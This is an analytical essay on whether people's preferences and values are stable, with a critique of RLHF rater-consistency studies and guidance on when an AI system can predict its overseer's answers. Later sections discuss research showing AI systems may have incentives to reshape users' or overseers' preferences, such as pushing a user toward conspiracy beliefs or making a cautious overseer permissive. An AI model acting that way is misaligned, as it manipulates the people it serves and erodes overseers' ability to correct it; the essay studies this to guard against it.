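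In 2017, Renato Frey and colleagues used 39 measures of all these kinds and extracted a general factor, a single score for what the measures had in common, much as psychologists do with intelligence tests. According to *Brain–Behavior Associations for Risk Taking Depend on the Measures Used*, this factor accounted for 61% of the variation that their model explained. Among 109 people retested after six months, the general factor had a retest reliability of 0.85, and many of the behavioural measures were much less reliable.

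Part of this difference is arithmetic. When a researcher averages several answers that reflect the same disposition, their random errors tend to cancel out. If single answers have a retest correlation of r, the average of k such answers has a retest correlation of

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If each answer has a retest correlation of 0.40, the average of ten answers has a retest correlation of 4 / 4.6, or 0.87, even though people are no more certain about any single question. Averaging may partly explain why Helzer and colleagues found that people differ reliably in how utilitarian they are.

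But averaging can't be the whole explanation. *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity of risk preference measures* (2025) combines data on 358 measures and accounts for the number of items in each. Propensity and frequency measures were still much more stable than behavioural ones, and only somewhat less stable than personality questionnaires.

A defender of discovery could reasonably say that people have learned from experience how cautious they are, and that an artificial gamble is a poor way to find out. But someone could also see herself as cautious, and tell researchers so every time they ask, while taking very different risks from one situation to the next. Because behavioural measures have low stability, her description would be a poor predictor of which gamble she will choose.

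### From stable values to a verdict

Suppose the road-safety official has to decide whether to require a tracking device in every car. The devices would save lives but would let the police see where people drive. In questionnaires over 12 years, she has consistently ranked security above self-direction, which includes freedom. That ranking doesn't settle her decision.

Suppose she judges the gain in security to be 10 and the loss of freedom to be 13 on a common scale. If she gives security a weight of 3 and freedom a weight of 2, the gain counts for 30 and the loss for 26, so she approves the devices. If the weights are 5 and 4, the gain counts for 50 and the loss for 52, so she rejects them. She ranks security above freedom in both cases, so the ranking isn't enough to decide. She also needs a rate of exchange between the two, which people also lacked when they compared lives with dollars.

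Even if her weights were fixed, her judgment could still change, because she also has to estimate how much freedom the devices take away. Her estimate may be higher if the description begins with the police than if it begins with the accident victims. Schwartz's questionnaires don't measure her weights in a particular trade-off or how she interprets the case.

The available evidence suggests a large gap between the principles people say they hold and the decisions they make. In *Sensitivity to Moral Principles*, Bostyn and colleagues (2021) found that stated principles only weakly predicted decisions in sacrificial dilemmas. They conclude that such decisions come from several processes and do not simply express a philosophical ideal. Sacrificial dilemmas are an extreme test because researchers designed them to set principles against each other.

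The evidence on ordinary political questions is more mixed. *Longitudinal analysis of the relation between changes in human values and social attitudes* (2025) uses data from the Dutch panel from 2008 to 2020 to look for cases where a value predicts a later change in an attitude, or the reverse. Most of these links involved attitudes to marriage and income equality, and the fewest involved attitudes to foreigners and euthanasia. People may well feel that two of their values conflict over euthanasia, though the study does not establish that this is why it had few links.

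Stable values do help predict a choice when they all favour the same option. If one programme saves more lives, costs less and restricts nobody, anyone who cares about those things will choose it, however she weighs them. An AI system with only the official's value scores could safely predict that choice, but it would have little basis for predicting her verdict on the tracking devices.

### Experience or age?

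People's values seem to become more stable as they grow older. In Vecchione and colleagues' study, the average correlation rose from 0.69 over the first four years to 0.77 over the next four, with the same people and questionnaire. In the Dutch panel, the 12-year correlation was 0.34 for Millennials and 0.47 for Baby Boomers. Smallenbroek and colleagues analysed German panels that ran for 18 and 26 years, and found that all the values they studied changed up to age 40.

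This is what Plott would expect if adults spend their twenties and thirties finding out what matters to them. But experience is not the only thing that changes with age. Older people change jobs, homes and partners less often, so they have fewer occasions to reconsider their priorities. They may also understand the questionnaire better than teenagers do, which would raise the correlations even if their values were no more stable. The Dutch panel also cannot separate the effects of age and generation. Its youngest members were the Millennials, and it cannot show whether they will be as steady at 60 as the Baby Boomers were.

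If experience were the main cause of stable values, stability should rise, or at least not fall, as people gain experience. Milfont and colleagues found that women's conservation values became less stable after 50. The oldest Dutch generation, with a 12-year correlation of 0.40, was also less stable than the Baby Boomers, though Leijen and colleagues found no significant difference between the two generations when they compared people's own value profiles. They suggest that approaching death may make people reconsider their priorities, or that cognitive decline may make some of them less reliable respondents. Discovered values would remain intact only under the second explanation.

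Kiley and Vaisey's results raise a different problem for Plott. If people acquire most of their dispositions early in life, from parents, school and friends, those dispositions were stable before adult experience could reveal them. People would have lasting preferences, as Plott says, but those preferences would come from upbringing rather than from trying the alternatives.

People also get little feedback on their values. A man who has rated equality as very important since he was 20 may have lived under only one social arrangement, and he can't learn from his own life whether his rating was right. He is like the players in Delaney and colleagues' game who never bought the fruits they underrated, except that in his case there may be no true value to find.

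Major life events come closest to giving people new evidence about their values. In *Continuity and Change in Values in Midlife*, Stockard, Carpenter and Kahle (2014) test whether adults' values stay largely the same or keep responding to new events, using a nine-year panel of people who were 45 on average at the start. *Do Values Change After Major Life Events?* (2026) pools studies of such events to see whether people reorder their values afterwards, without predicting a direction. Reordering would show that experience matters, but not that it reveals values people already had. A woman who becomes a parent might learn that she had always cared about security, or she might start caring about it then.

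To tell learning from ageing, researchers would have to compare people of the same age who differ in relevant experience, and check whether the more experienced gave steadier answers afterwards. They would also need to know why some people had the experience. Smallenbroek and colleagues describe a study of police trainees that suggested those who already held certain values strongly were the ones who developed them further. Random assignment, which List could use to hand out trading cards to visitors at a card show, is not possible for experiences such as becoming a parent or a police officer.

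## Repeated ratings in the data used to train AI systems

Panel researchers ask people the same questions over many years, but developers of AI systems usually ask a rater about each item only once. In RLHF, raters compare replies to the same request or score them one at a time. Developers use these judgments to fit a reward model, a program that gives higher scores to the replies people preferred, and then train the AI system to produce replies that score highly. This procedure assumes that each rater has a preference between the replies, that her answer expresses it, and that combining many answers cancels out the errors.

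The usual formula, as *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) gives it, is

P(a preferred to b) = σ(R(a) − R(b))

R is the number the reward model gives to a reply, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns the difference between two replies' numbers into a probability. If 75% of answers favour reply a, the fitted difference is about 1.1. That difference is the same whether three-quarters of the raters always pick a and the rest never do, or every rater would pick a on three days out of four.

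In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) doubt that raters' answers always express genuine preferences. They concede that raters' choices probably rest on stable preferences when one reply is clearly better than another. They worry more about judgments of harm, political neutrality or emotional support, where they think people often construct an answer on the spot, as Slovic argued.

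### Searching existing data for repeats

Ghafouri and colleagues had no retest designed for their question, so they searched two existing datasets for cases where one rater had judged nearly the same thing twice. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), 1,500 people talked to 21 language models and scored each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as a number from 1 to 100. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people each rated how harmful 150 requests to an AI system were, from 0 to 100.

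To find near-repeats, Ghafouri and colleagues used a program that estimates how similar two texts are in meaning. They called a pair inconsistent if the rater's two scores differed by at least 15 points. By this definition, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent. In an appendix, they report a much higher rate for PRISM at the same similarity cutoff (54.9% of nearly 44,000 pairs) without explaining the difference.

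Of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM, 135 involved identical requests, but only 65 of those also involved identical replies. In the other 70, the replies differed at least slightly, and the rater may simply have liked one better. Ghafouri and colleagues narrowed the 65 down to 44 in which the same model had written both replies, and sorted these into four kinds:

| Kind of response | What it means | Example of one rater's scores for the same reply | Cases |
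|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The rater has no preference but has to answer | 10, 50 and 100 for a polite response to "Hello" | 25 |
| Constructed preference | The rater builds an answer from whatever is salient | 87 and 54 for a noncommittal reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 14 |
| Measurement artifact | The rater misreads the item or misuses the scale | 47 and 1 for a reply that only repeated the question | 4 |
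| Genuine preference | The rater has a real attitude, though perhaps not a fully formed one | 63 and 85 for a reply agreeing with a political statement | 1 |

They sorted the cases partly by asking whether anyone could plausibly hold a lasting preference about such content, so it is unsurprising that all 18 cases involving greetings and other generic remarks were classed as non-attitudes. All 44 cases had gaps of at least 15 points to begin with, so they can't be used to estimate how often raters score a repeated item consistently.

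Some of the 44 may not be repeats over time. After the opening turn of a PRISM conversation, raters saw two replies from the same model together, and a model can easily produce the same short reply twice. In four of the published examples, one of the scores is exactly 50, the middle of the scale, so a few raters may have barely moved the slider. Kirk and colleagues accept that scoring on a scale adds some noise to each person's ratings.

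### Rewordings and real differences

The 673 comparisons in PluriHarms come from seven pairs of requests. Ghafouri and colleagues judged three of the pairs equivalent in meaning. On those three, 70.8% of raters' paired scores were within 15 points of each other and 16.7% were more than 30 points apart. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing.

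Average scores for the two reactor requests were 79.6 and 64.7. Random error alone would leave the averages about equal, so the wording probably shifted many people's scores in the same direction. They may have judged the same content differently or seen a difference in content that the researchers did not.

In the other four pairs, the researchers judged one request more harmful, for example because it asked for more graphic detail. A careful rater should give that request a higher score. In 106 of the 240 comparisons counted as inconsistent, the rater did so by more than 15 points. Ghafouri and colleagues call these answers consistent in their closer analysis of the seven pairs. Counting them as consistent lowers the rate of inconsistency from 36% to 20%.

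Programs that measure similarity are also a rough guide to whether people will see two texts as equivalent. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared one such program's scores with people's judgments of how similar pairs of AI replies were in meaning, and found a correlation of only 0.42. They used a different program from Ghafouri and colleagues, and compared replies rather than requests. Changes in wording can also affect people much more than they affect a language model. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) reports that rewording a set of items moved people's ratings by 2.20 points on average and GPT-4's by 0.42.

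### Does the filter remove noise or discernment?

Ghafouri and colleagues' most striking claim is that removing highly inconsistent raters flips the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of the PluriHarms requests and moves the average rating by 13.2 points. This claim rests on another measure, the inconsistency ratio. For each rater and each theme, such as self-harm, it is

ratio = variance of her scores within the theme / average variance of equally large random sets of her scores

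They treat a ratio well below 1 as a sign of stable preferences and a ratio near 1 as a sign of weak or absent ones.

However, no request in a theme repeats another, and Li and colleagues chose the requests to differ in harmfulness. They had a language model write 11 versions of each of several thousand requests, from completely benign to unambiguously harmful, and picked 150 from the results. Suppose two people rate five requests on one theme, ordered from mild to severe, and random sets of either person's scores have an average variance of 800.

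| | Scores | Variance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater who judges each request | 10, 30, 50, 70, 90 | 800 | 1 |
| Rater who judges by topic | 90, 90, 90, 90, 90 | 0 | 0 |

A filter based on this ratio would remove the more discerning rater, even if both raters would give the same scores a week later. With this proxy, sensitivity to content can therefore look like noise. This may have happened in Ghafouri and colleagues' data, since in their own statistical model the ratio varied more between themes (a variance of 0.036) than between raters (0.008). Themes would differ in this way if some contained a wider range of requests than others.

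They also found that raters with low ratios gave higher harm ratings (the correlation between the ratio and the average rating was −0.65), and concluded that inconsistent raters are more permissive. But someone who gives the highest harm rating to everything on a dangerous theme will have a low ratio and a high average without being any more stable than other people.

The two headline numbers also need correcting. The 13.2-point figure is the gap between the average ratings of the more consistent and less consistent halves of the raters. If the halves are the same size, removing the less consistent half raises the overall average by only half the gap, or 6.6 points.

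To count flipped verdicts, Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five raters for each request and took the majority's view. Drawing only from the more consistent half of raters changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 requests (11.3%), and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. These add up to 28, or 18.7%, so the published 18.6% seems to combine the effects of two opposite filters. Ghafouri and colleagues don't report how many verdicts would change if they removed half the raters at random. Some surely would, because Li and colleagues deliberately chose mostly borderline requests.

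### Asking the same rater twice

The raters may still be unstable, but researchers can only find out by showing them the same item again, and few do. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) cites a count of more than 80,000 papers in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research on language technology, of which only 56 reported test-retest reliability. Cost is a poor excuse, since Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of the items would add $250 to a $5,000 project.

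Several recent studies have asked the same people to judge the same items twice. *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2025) did this for four language-labelling tasks. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten people chose between pairs of AI replies to questions they had once asked ChatGPT, then chose again three days later. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two people labelled contrasting phrases in research papers, including whether they found them annoying, without knowing which items were repeats. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators scored texts for subjectivity and later rescored 250 of them. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), an expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labelled each segment's role in the story, then repeated the work months later.

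| Task | Agreement with own earlier answer |
|---|---|
| Four language-labelling tasks | about 75% |
| Choosing between AI replies | 68% (51 of 75) |
| Labelling phrases in research papers | 76% and 84% (61 and 67 of 80) |
| Scoring texts for subjectivity | moderate correlation for both annotators |
| Dividing myths into segments | much the same divisions |
| Labelling the segments | different labels in every myth |

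The percentages are not strictly comparable, because more labels give people more ways to change their answer. But people who rate text often seem to disagree with themselves about a fifth to a third of the time, in one case within days. People's verdicts on moral dilemmas were also inconsistent after only a week.

The choices between AI replies offer a small test of the concession about clear differences in quality. When people had called one reply "much better", they preferred it again in 73.9% of 46 comparisons, compared with 58.6% of 29 when they had called it "slightly better". The difference is in the expected direction, but with so few comparisons it could be due to chance. People could also answer "about the same", so some of those who changed their answer may have moved only to a tie.

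Low agreement does not always mean that a rater has no settled view. The expert who relabelled the myths used much the same sequence of functions both times but started it one segment apart, so most of the labels a retest would compare had changed even though the expert's reading of the story was largely the same. In the Estonian study, the two annotators' second scores agreed with each other (a correlation of 0.68) more closely than either person's second scores agreed with their first. Random wavering would not bring them together like this. They may have learned how to use the scale, although the researchers had picked many of the texts because the two had disagreed on them, which left a lot of room for agreement to improve.

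Using AI judges instead of human raters doesn't eliminate inconsistent ratings. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), language models judged the same AI replies three times, and even the most reliable model gave the same verdict each time in only 61.3% of cases.

### What repeated answers can tell us

Measuring how often raters give the same answer when asked twice reveals little about how many of them have a settled answer. Suppose developers ask two imaginary groups of raters whether a reply is harmful, yes or no. In the wavering group, each rater gives her usual answer 90% of the time, and that answer is yes for half the group and no for the other half. In the divided group, 64% always give the same answer, with half of them saying yes and half no, while the other 36% toss a coin each time. Nobody in either group remembers her earlier answers.

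| | Wavering group | Divided group |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer twice | 82% | 82% |
| Same answer three times | 73% | 73% |
| Same answer four times | 65.6% | 68.5% |
| Two yes and two no | 4.9% | 13.5% |

A rater in the wavering group gives her usual answer 90% of the time. Her two answers match if she gives the usual one twice or the other one twice, so the chance of a match is 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%. In the divided group, 64% of raters always repeat their answer. The other 36% answer by coin toss, so their two answers match half the time, and the group's overall rate is 0.64 + 0.36 × 0.5, which is also 82%.

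Asking a third time can't separate the groups. Among a rater's three yes-or-no answers, either all three pairs match or exactly one does. If U is the share of raters who give the same answer all three times, the average share of matching pairs is U + (1 − U)/3. Setting this equal to 0.82 gives U = 0.73, whatever the raters are like.

Asking a fourth time does separate them, but the rates of unanimous answers differ so little (65.6% and 68.5%) that researchers would need roughly 2,000 raters to distinguish them reliably. Even splits are far more informative, because coin-tossers produce them often and people with a usual answer rarely do. About 70 raters would be enough to distinguish the rates of even splits, 13.5% and 4.9%.

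In either group, someone who has given the same answer twice will give it a third time with probability 0.73/0.82, or 89%, so an AI system could predict both groups equally well. But the difference between the groups matters when deciding whether an answer is fixed. In the divided group, 22% of those who matched are coin-tossers who happened to give the same answer twice, and they have no usual answer to predict.

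Dropping every rater who contradicts herself also affects the two groups differently, though it removes 18% of the raters from each. In the wavering group, all the raters removed had a usual answer and gave a different one by mistake. In the divided group, all of them were answering at random, and an equal number of raters who answered at random stay in the data because they happened not to contradict themselves.

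The 68% agreement about AI replies is just as ambiguous. Ignoring ties, it could mean that each rater picks her usual reply 80% of the time, or that 36% of the preferences are firm and the other 64% are random.

A rater who gives the same answer on different days has met only one condition for a fixed answer. Her answer could still change from yes to no when someone rewords the request, as may have happened with the person who scored the two reactor requests 100 and 0.

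## On which questions an overseer's answer can be treated as fixed

Before relying on a prediction of the overseer's answer, an AI system could check whether her answer is stable by repeating and rewording the question. But doing this for every question would interrupt her more often than asking each question once instead of predicting the answer. The system's designer therefore has to judge beforehand whether the overseer probably has a fixed answer, based on the kind of question and the overseer's experience with it.

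The overseer may also have a fixed answer that the system doesn't know. In that case the system should ask her, though it can predict her answer if it already has good evidence of it. If she has no fixed answer, asking will still produce an answer, but the system shouldn't apply it to other cases.

### Five tests

| Question for the designer | Kind of evidence behind it | Strength |
|---|---|---|
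| Has she often faced this kind of question? | Field experiments with traders, shoppers' records | Moderate, and only for very similar decisions |
| Has she experienced the consequences, in varied cases? | Mathematical models, a computer game, small experiments with feedback | Moderate for consistency, weak for learning tastes |
| Does she give the same answer later, and in equivalent wording? | Retests, experiments that change the way of asking | Strong, but someone has to run the test on the question itself |
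| Does the answer depend on one value, not a trade-off between several? | Choice experiments, panel studies of values | Strong |
| Does the question ask for a direction, not an amount? | Experiments on pricing and anchoring | Moderate |

Practice could make an answer steady even if the overseer first constructed it. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) describe a decision in three steps. A person judges the options by each of her values, weighs the values against one another where she can, and then decides. With experience, they add, she may store the result of a step and reuse it. She has no stored result for an unfamiliar conflict, and Franklin and colleagues report that people often resolve such conflicts inconsistently, depending on their circumstances and how the issue is presented. Only practice at very similar decisions should count, because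 practice at buying food gave shoppers no clear advantage with gambles.

Practice without consequences may only form a habit, and she learns little about which of two things she prefers if she always has them together, like the coffee and cake.

Only retesting and rewording check the answer itself, so a designer should trust them over the other checks when they conflict. She can run both at once by asking, say, 200 overseers a question and asking again a week later, with the same wording for half and an equivalent wording for the rest. If 15% of those who see the same wording change their answers and 35% of those who see the new wording do, the rewording probably accounts for about 20 percentage points. She shouldn't require that rewording have no effect. *Values and preferences*, a review article, contends that preferences are always constructed if "constructed" just means sensitive to context.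 A reasonable standard is that ordinary rewordings rarely turn a yes into a no.

How the overseer weighs her values matters only when they conflict, as they did over the tracking devices, and in those cases she may have no settled weights. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone choosing between staying in a democracy, where she risks severe poverty, and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may prefer neither option and yet not like them equally, which they call a preferential gap. A small improvement to one option can distinguish a gap from a tie. An extra $100 a year in one country should decide the matter if she liked the two equally, so if she still can't choose, she has a gap.

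An overseer's answer about which option they prefer is safer to treat as fixed than their answer about how much an option is worth. In Ariely and colleagues' noise experiments, anchors moved prices but had no detectable effect on the ranking. Treating the preferred option as fixed still isn't completely safe, because it changes in a preference reversal.

The tests overlap, so a designer shouldn't treat each pass as independent evidence. A question about an unfamiliar trade-off that has to be answered with an amount will fail several of them for much the same reason.

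### May an agent delete the overseer's only backup?

Suppose an agent is freeing up disk space and finds the only backup of its overseer's files. She may never have been asked whether to delete an only backup, but she has often decided whether to keep a copy of something, and she has probably lost a file at some point. The question needs only a yes or a no. Keeping the backup uses some disk space, but almost everything else she cares about favours keeping it. Nobody has run a retest on this question, but she is unlikely to change her answer if it is asked in equivalent words that make clear no other copy exists. The agent should predict that she would say no and leave the backup alone.

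Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) formalize cases like this in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They write θ for a person's state of mind, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions, and give each θ its own reward function. They call a situation "normatively unambiguous" if some course of action is best according to every θ she could come to have. The backup case nearly qualifies, because the overseer will want to keep the backup whether she is rested or rushed.

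She might have a reason to want it gone, such as a promise to erase the patients' records it contains. If the agent sees any sign of this, it should ask, because the question has become a trade-off.

One of the two possible mistakes would also waste far more of her time than the other. Suppose answering a question takes her a minute, keeping an unwanted backup wastes ten minutes, and losing a backup she needed destroys 5,000 minutes of work. Keeping a backup without asking saves her time on average if the chance that she wants it deleted is below 1 in 10. Deleting it without asking saves her time only if the chance that she wants it kept is below 1 in 5,000. To be 95% confident of that from her record alone, the agent would need to have seen her approve about 15,000 similar deletions in a row. So the agent may keep a backup without asking if it predicts she would refuse the deletion, but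 it should ask before deleting one even if it predicts she would approve.

### Which of two summaries is clearer?

An overseer who reads summaries every day has plenty of practice with varied material. She gets quick feedback, because she has to reread any summary that is unclear. To say which of two summaries is clearer, she only has to choose one, and she is judging mostly one value, although some readers may confuse clarity with brevity.

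Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that ratings of this sort are judgments of "goodness-of-a-kind". The rater judges how well a text meets a standard such as helpfulness, not how much she wants it. A designer can then check her ratings against other evidence. If she rates summaries for clarity, for example, he could test whether readers of each summary can answer questions about the original document.

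The retest of choices between AI replies is less encouraging, with only 68% agreement. It didn't cover clarity, and some of the pairs were probably close, but 68% is too low to assume that every such choice is fixed.

The system should begin by asking the overseer to choose between pairs of summaries. One overseer may always want the conclusion first, while another always wants the background first. Both standards are steady, but the system can't predict which one an overseer holds until it has seen some of her choices. Once it has seen enough, including a few repeated pairs, it can predict her choice between summaries that clearly differ in the ways she cares about. When two summaries are nearly tied, it can use either, as long as it doesn't record its pick as her preference.

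It should also keep asking occasionally. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that the usual training methods optimize a model against a snapshot of preferences, which does not update as users and the world change. An overseer who moves from writing briefings to approving budgets may want a different kind of summary.

### How much privacy for a little more accuracy?

Suppose a health service plans a new kind of screening programme that looks for early signs of a disease in people's medical records. The overseer has to decide how many years of records the programme may read. Of every 20,000 people screened, 100 have the disease. The programme would find 90 of them by reading two years of records and 91 by reading ten.

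An AI system could describe this gain in at least three accurate ways:

- The programme finds 91% of cases instead of 90%.
- It misses 10% fewer cases.
- It finds one more case among 20,000 people, after reading another 160,000 years of medical history.

An overseer could easily approve the ten years after reading the second description and refuse after reading the third. She has no experience with such programmes, and most of the consequences would fall on patients. She also has to name an amount, which depends on a trade-off between privacy and health. She may have a preferential gap, in which case finding two more cases instead of one wouldn't settle the matter for her. A retest would not be enough to show that her answer is fixed, because she might repeat her first figure only from memory.

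The system should treat the overseer's answer as not yet settled. There would be no definite answer to predict, and her first answer might reflect the question's wording more than her values. Payne, Bettman and Schkade (1999), in *Measuring Constructed Preferences*, say that measuring such preferences is closer to architecture than to archaeology, because the person builds a set of values during the process. They propose a "building code" to prevent faults in the construction, and argue that the code should depend on whether the purpose is design or prediction. *Measuring Labile Values* adds that an interactive procedure may be unavoidable.

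In such a procedure for the screening programme, the overseer could be given all three descriptions and several contrasting cases. She could both state a number of years and choose between complete programmes, and the system could then point out any contradictions. If her answers still conflict, the system should report the conflict to her rather than average the answers.

The overseer may have to decide before she has a settled view, and the health service can follow her decision. The system should record it as a decision about this programme, with a review date, and not as a measure of how much she values privacy.

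### When the prediction changes the answer

A system could save its overseer time by showing her its prediction of her answer and asking her to confirm it, but her agreement would be poor evidence that the prediction was right. For example, if 60 out of 100 overseers would approve a plan without seeing a prediction, and seeing a prediction of approval persuades half of the other 40, then 80 would approve the plan after seeing the prediction.

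| Prediction shown | Overseers who approve | Overseers who reject | Apparent accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 40 | – |
| "You will approve" | 80 | 20 | 80% |
| "You will reject" | 30 | 70 | 70% |

The system looks fairly accurate whichever prediction it shows. If developers then train it on these answers, it will learn partly from its own influence.

The real effect could be much smaller, since the results on anchoring are mixed, and it probably also depends on the question. *Measuring Labile Values* warns that when people don't have well-formed values, the way they are asked may do much to shape those values, and the questioner can introduce errors or make their judgments too extreme. *Constructive Alignment* cites research in which making a choice changed people's preferences mostly when those preferences were weak or uncertain. Showing a prediction is therefore likely to do more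 harm in the screening case than in the backup case.

Designers can reduce the problem by recording the overseer's answer before they show her the prediction. If that takes too long, they can hide the prediction on a random tenth of questions and compare those answers with the ones she gives after seeing it. *Constructive Alignment* distinguishes the actions an AI system chooses from the structure of the interaction, such as how it frames options and asks for input. The order in which an overseer sees things is part of that structure, so designers can change it without retraining the model.

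### When the AI chooses the overseer's experiences

An AI system can also influence what its overseer learns. Suppose the screening system tells her only about patients whose illness it caught early by reading old records. She never hears about anyone whose records leaked. After a year she has plenty of practice and gives steady answers, but she has experienced only one side of the trade-off.

An agent that defers to a mentor, like Cohen and Hutter's, asks less often as it learns. Its overseer then gets less practice, and if the agent asks only when it is unsure, she practises mostly on unusual cases. This gradually removes the experience that made her answers predictable, even if nobody intends it.

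A system may also have an incentive to change its overseer. Carroll and colleagues show this with an imaginary user, Bob, whose AI system can expose him to conspiracy theories. Bob initially rates the exposure at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates each further exposure at +100. If the designers score each step by what Bob thinks at the time, his running total is −100 after one step, 0 after two and +100 after three. A system that plans at least three steps ahead will therefore convert him, although he would have objected at the start. An overseer's approval could work as a reward in the same way, and a system might then benefit from making a cautious overseer permissive.

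Shortening the planning horizon is only a partial remedy. A system that looks one step ahead has no reason to convert Bob, but it may choose clickbait, which pleases a user immediately but reduces his trust later. Franklin and colleagues describe a similar feedback loop in commercial recommender systems, where recommendations change people's behavior, which in turn changes their preferences.

Carroll and colleagues' examples are deliberately simple. They show that such incentives can arise, but not how often real systems act on them. A sensible precaution is to have someone other than the system choose some of the overseer's cases at random from all the system's decisions.

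### Which preferences should an AI system serve?

Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers to this question and find a flaw in each:

| Objective | Whose judgment counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Can reward making her easier to please |
| Final reward | Hers at the end | Ignores what she thought before the AI influenced her |
| Initial reward | Hers at the start | Can lock in views she would have outgrown |
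| Natural shifts | Those she would have had without the AI | Gives up on helping her improve on them |
| Constrained real-time reward | Hers at each moment, but the AI may not alter how her views develop | Often leaves the AI little to do |
| Myopic reward | Hers now, ignoring all later effects | Can still reward influence that pays off at once |
| Privileged reward | One that the designers consider correct | Somebody has to choose it |
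| ParetoUD | Every one she could come to have | May permit only inaction |

The last of these is their own proposal. It requires a policy π to satisfy

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(doing nothing) for every θ

where EU_θ is the expected total reward as the person would judge it in state of mind θ. Among the policies that pass, the system picks one that it can't improve for one θ without making it worse for another. In the screening case, this rule would probably keep the older records closed, because the overseer could come to care so much about privacy that no gain in accuracy would justify opening them. Some patients would then go undiagnosed, which many people would not regard as a neutral result. Carroll and colleagues doubt that any definitive standard exists. They are nevertheless cautiously optimistic, because people generally manage to help one another acceptably without one.

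In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran take the same mathematical approach but object that a rule inaction always satisfies will often recommend inaction. They regard influence on preferences as unavoidable and propose to limit it. They propose that a system should not set a person's short-term wants against her lasting commitments or add to her factual errors, and that she should endorse the course of events afterwards. When the system is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open, which is another reason not to delete the backup.

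Their remaining limit is on how far and how fast a system may change someone's preferences. Designers compare the overseer's expected preferences with those she would have had under a baseline policy, and cap both the difference at each step and the total. Suppose she would have kept allowing three years of records under the baseline, but with the AI she allows four, then five, then six. The differences are 1, 2 and 3, which add up to 6. This is within a cap of 3 per step but exceeds a total cap of 5.

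Kanwal and Tran leave the baseline, the measure of distance and the caps for others to choose, so a designer can't yet use the proposal to decide what to permit. Requiring endorsement afterwards has the same weakness as the final-reward objective. A converted Bob would endorse his conversion, so the caps on influence would have to prevent it. They also recommend stricter requirements for systems with more influence. A tool that picks summaries would need fewer safeguards than an assistant that advises someone for years.

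Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who include Carroll, go further and reject preferences as the target. They discuss a proposal in AI research, closely resembling Plott's hypothesis, that an AI system should serve what a person would want if she were better informed. They accept this as a partial solution when people change by learning. But it gives no guidance when someone's informed preferences themselves change, for example because she has deliberately taken up a new way of life or has adapted to oppressive conditions.

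Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead have an AI system meet standards suited to its role, which the people affected should negotiate. *Positive Alignment* (2026) similarly holds that such standards may sometimes override preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that a good AI assistant admits that some choices are hard and helps the person make an informed decision without claiming to know which option is best. That is good advice for the screening programme, where patients' interests matter as well as the overseer's. Retests are still needed, because somebody has to judge whether a loss of privacy is proportionate, and that judgment may change with the wording as easily as a preference would.

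### The case for predicting ordinary answers

Most oversight questions are much easier than this. They might be about whether an agent should fix a typo, which folder it should use, or whether it should rerun a failed test. Even Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that in narrow contexts without sharp dilemmas, such as buying groceries or planning a trip, people often know how to weigh their values, and that a single reward function can then represent their preferences.

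Research may also make people look less stable than they are at work. Experimenters often choose moral dilemmas, gambles of nearly equal value or borderline requests because people waver on them. When an overseer wavers because two options are almost equally good, a wrong prediction usually does her little harm. For many routine decisions, then, a system can reasonably predict her answer even if nobody knows whether she discovered or constructed it.

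This argument has two limits. First, two options that seem almost equal to the overseer can still differ greatly for other people, as they might for the patients in the screening programme. Second, an agent needs its overseer's help more on some questions than on others. Suppose that out of 1,000 decisions, 950 are routine and 50 are hard, and that she would repeat her answer to 98% of the routine ones and 60% of the hard ones, or 96.1% overall. If the agent is unsure about only 100 of the decisions, all 50 hard ones and 50 routine ones, she would repeat her answer to just 79% of those. A designer who wants to replace questions with predictions should therefore run the retest on the questions the agent would otherwise have asked.
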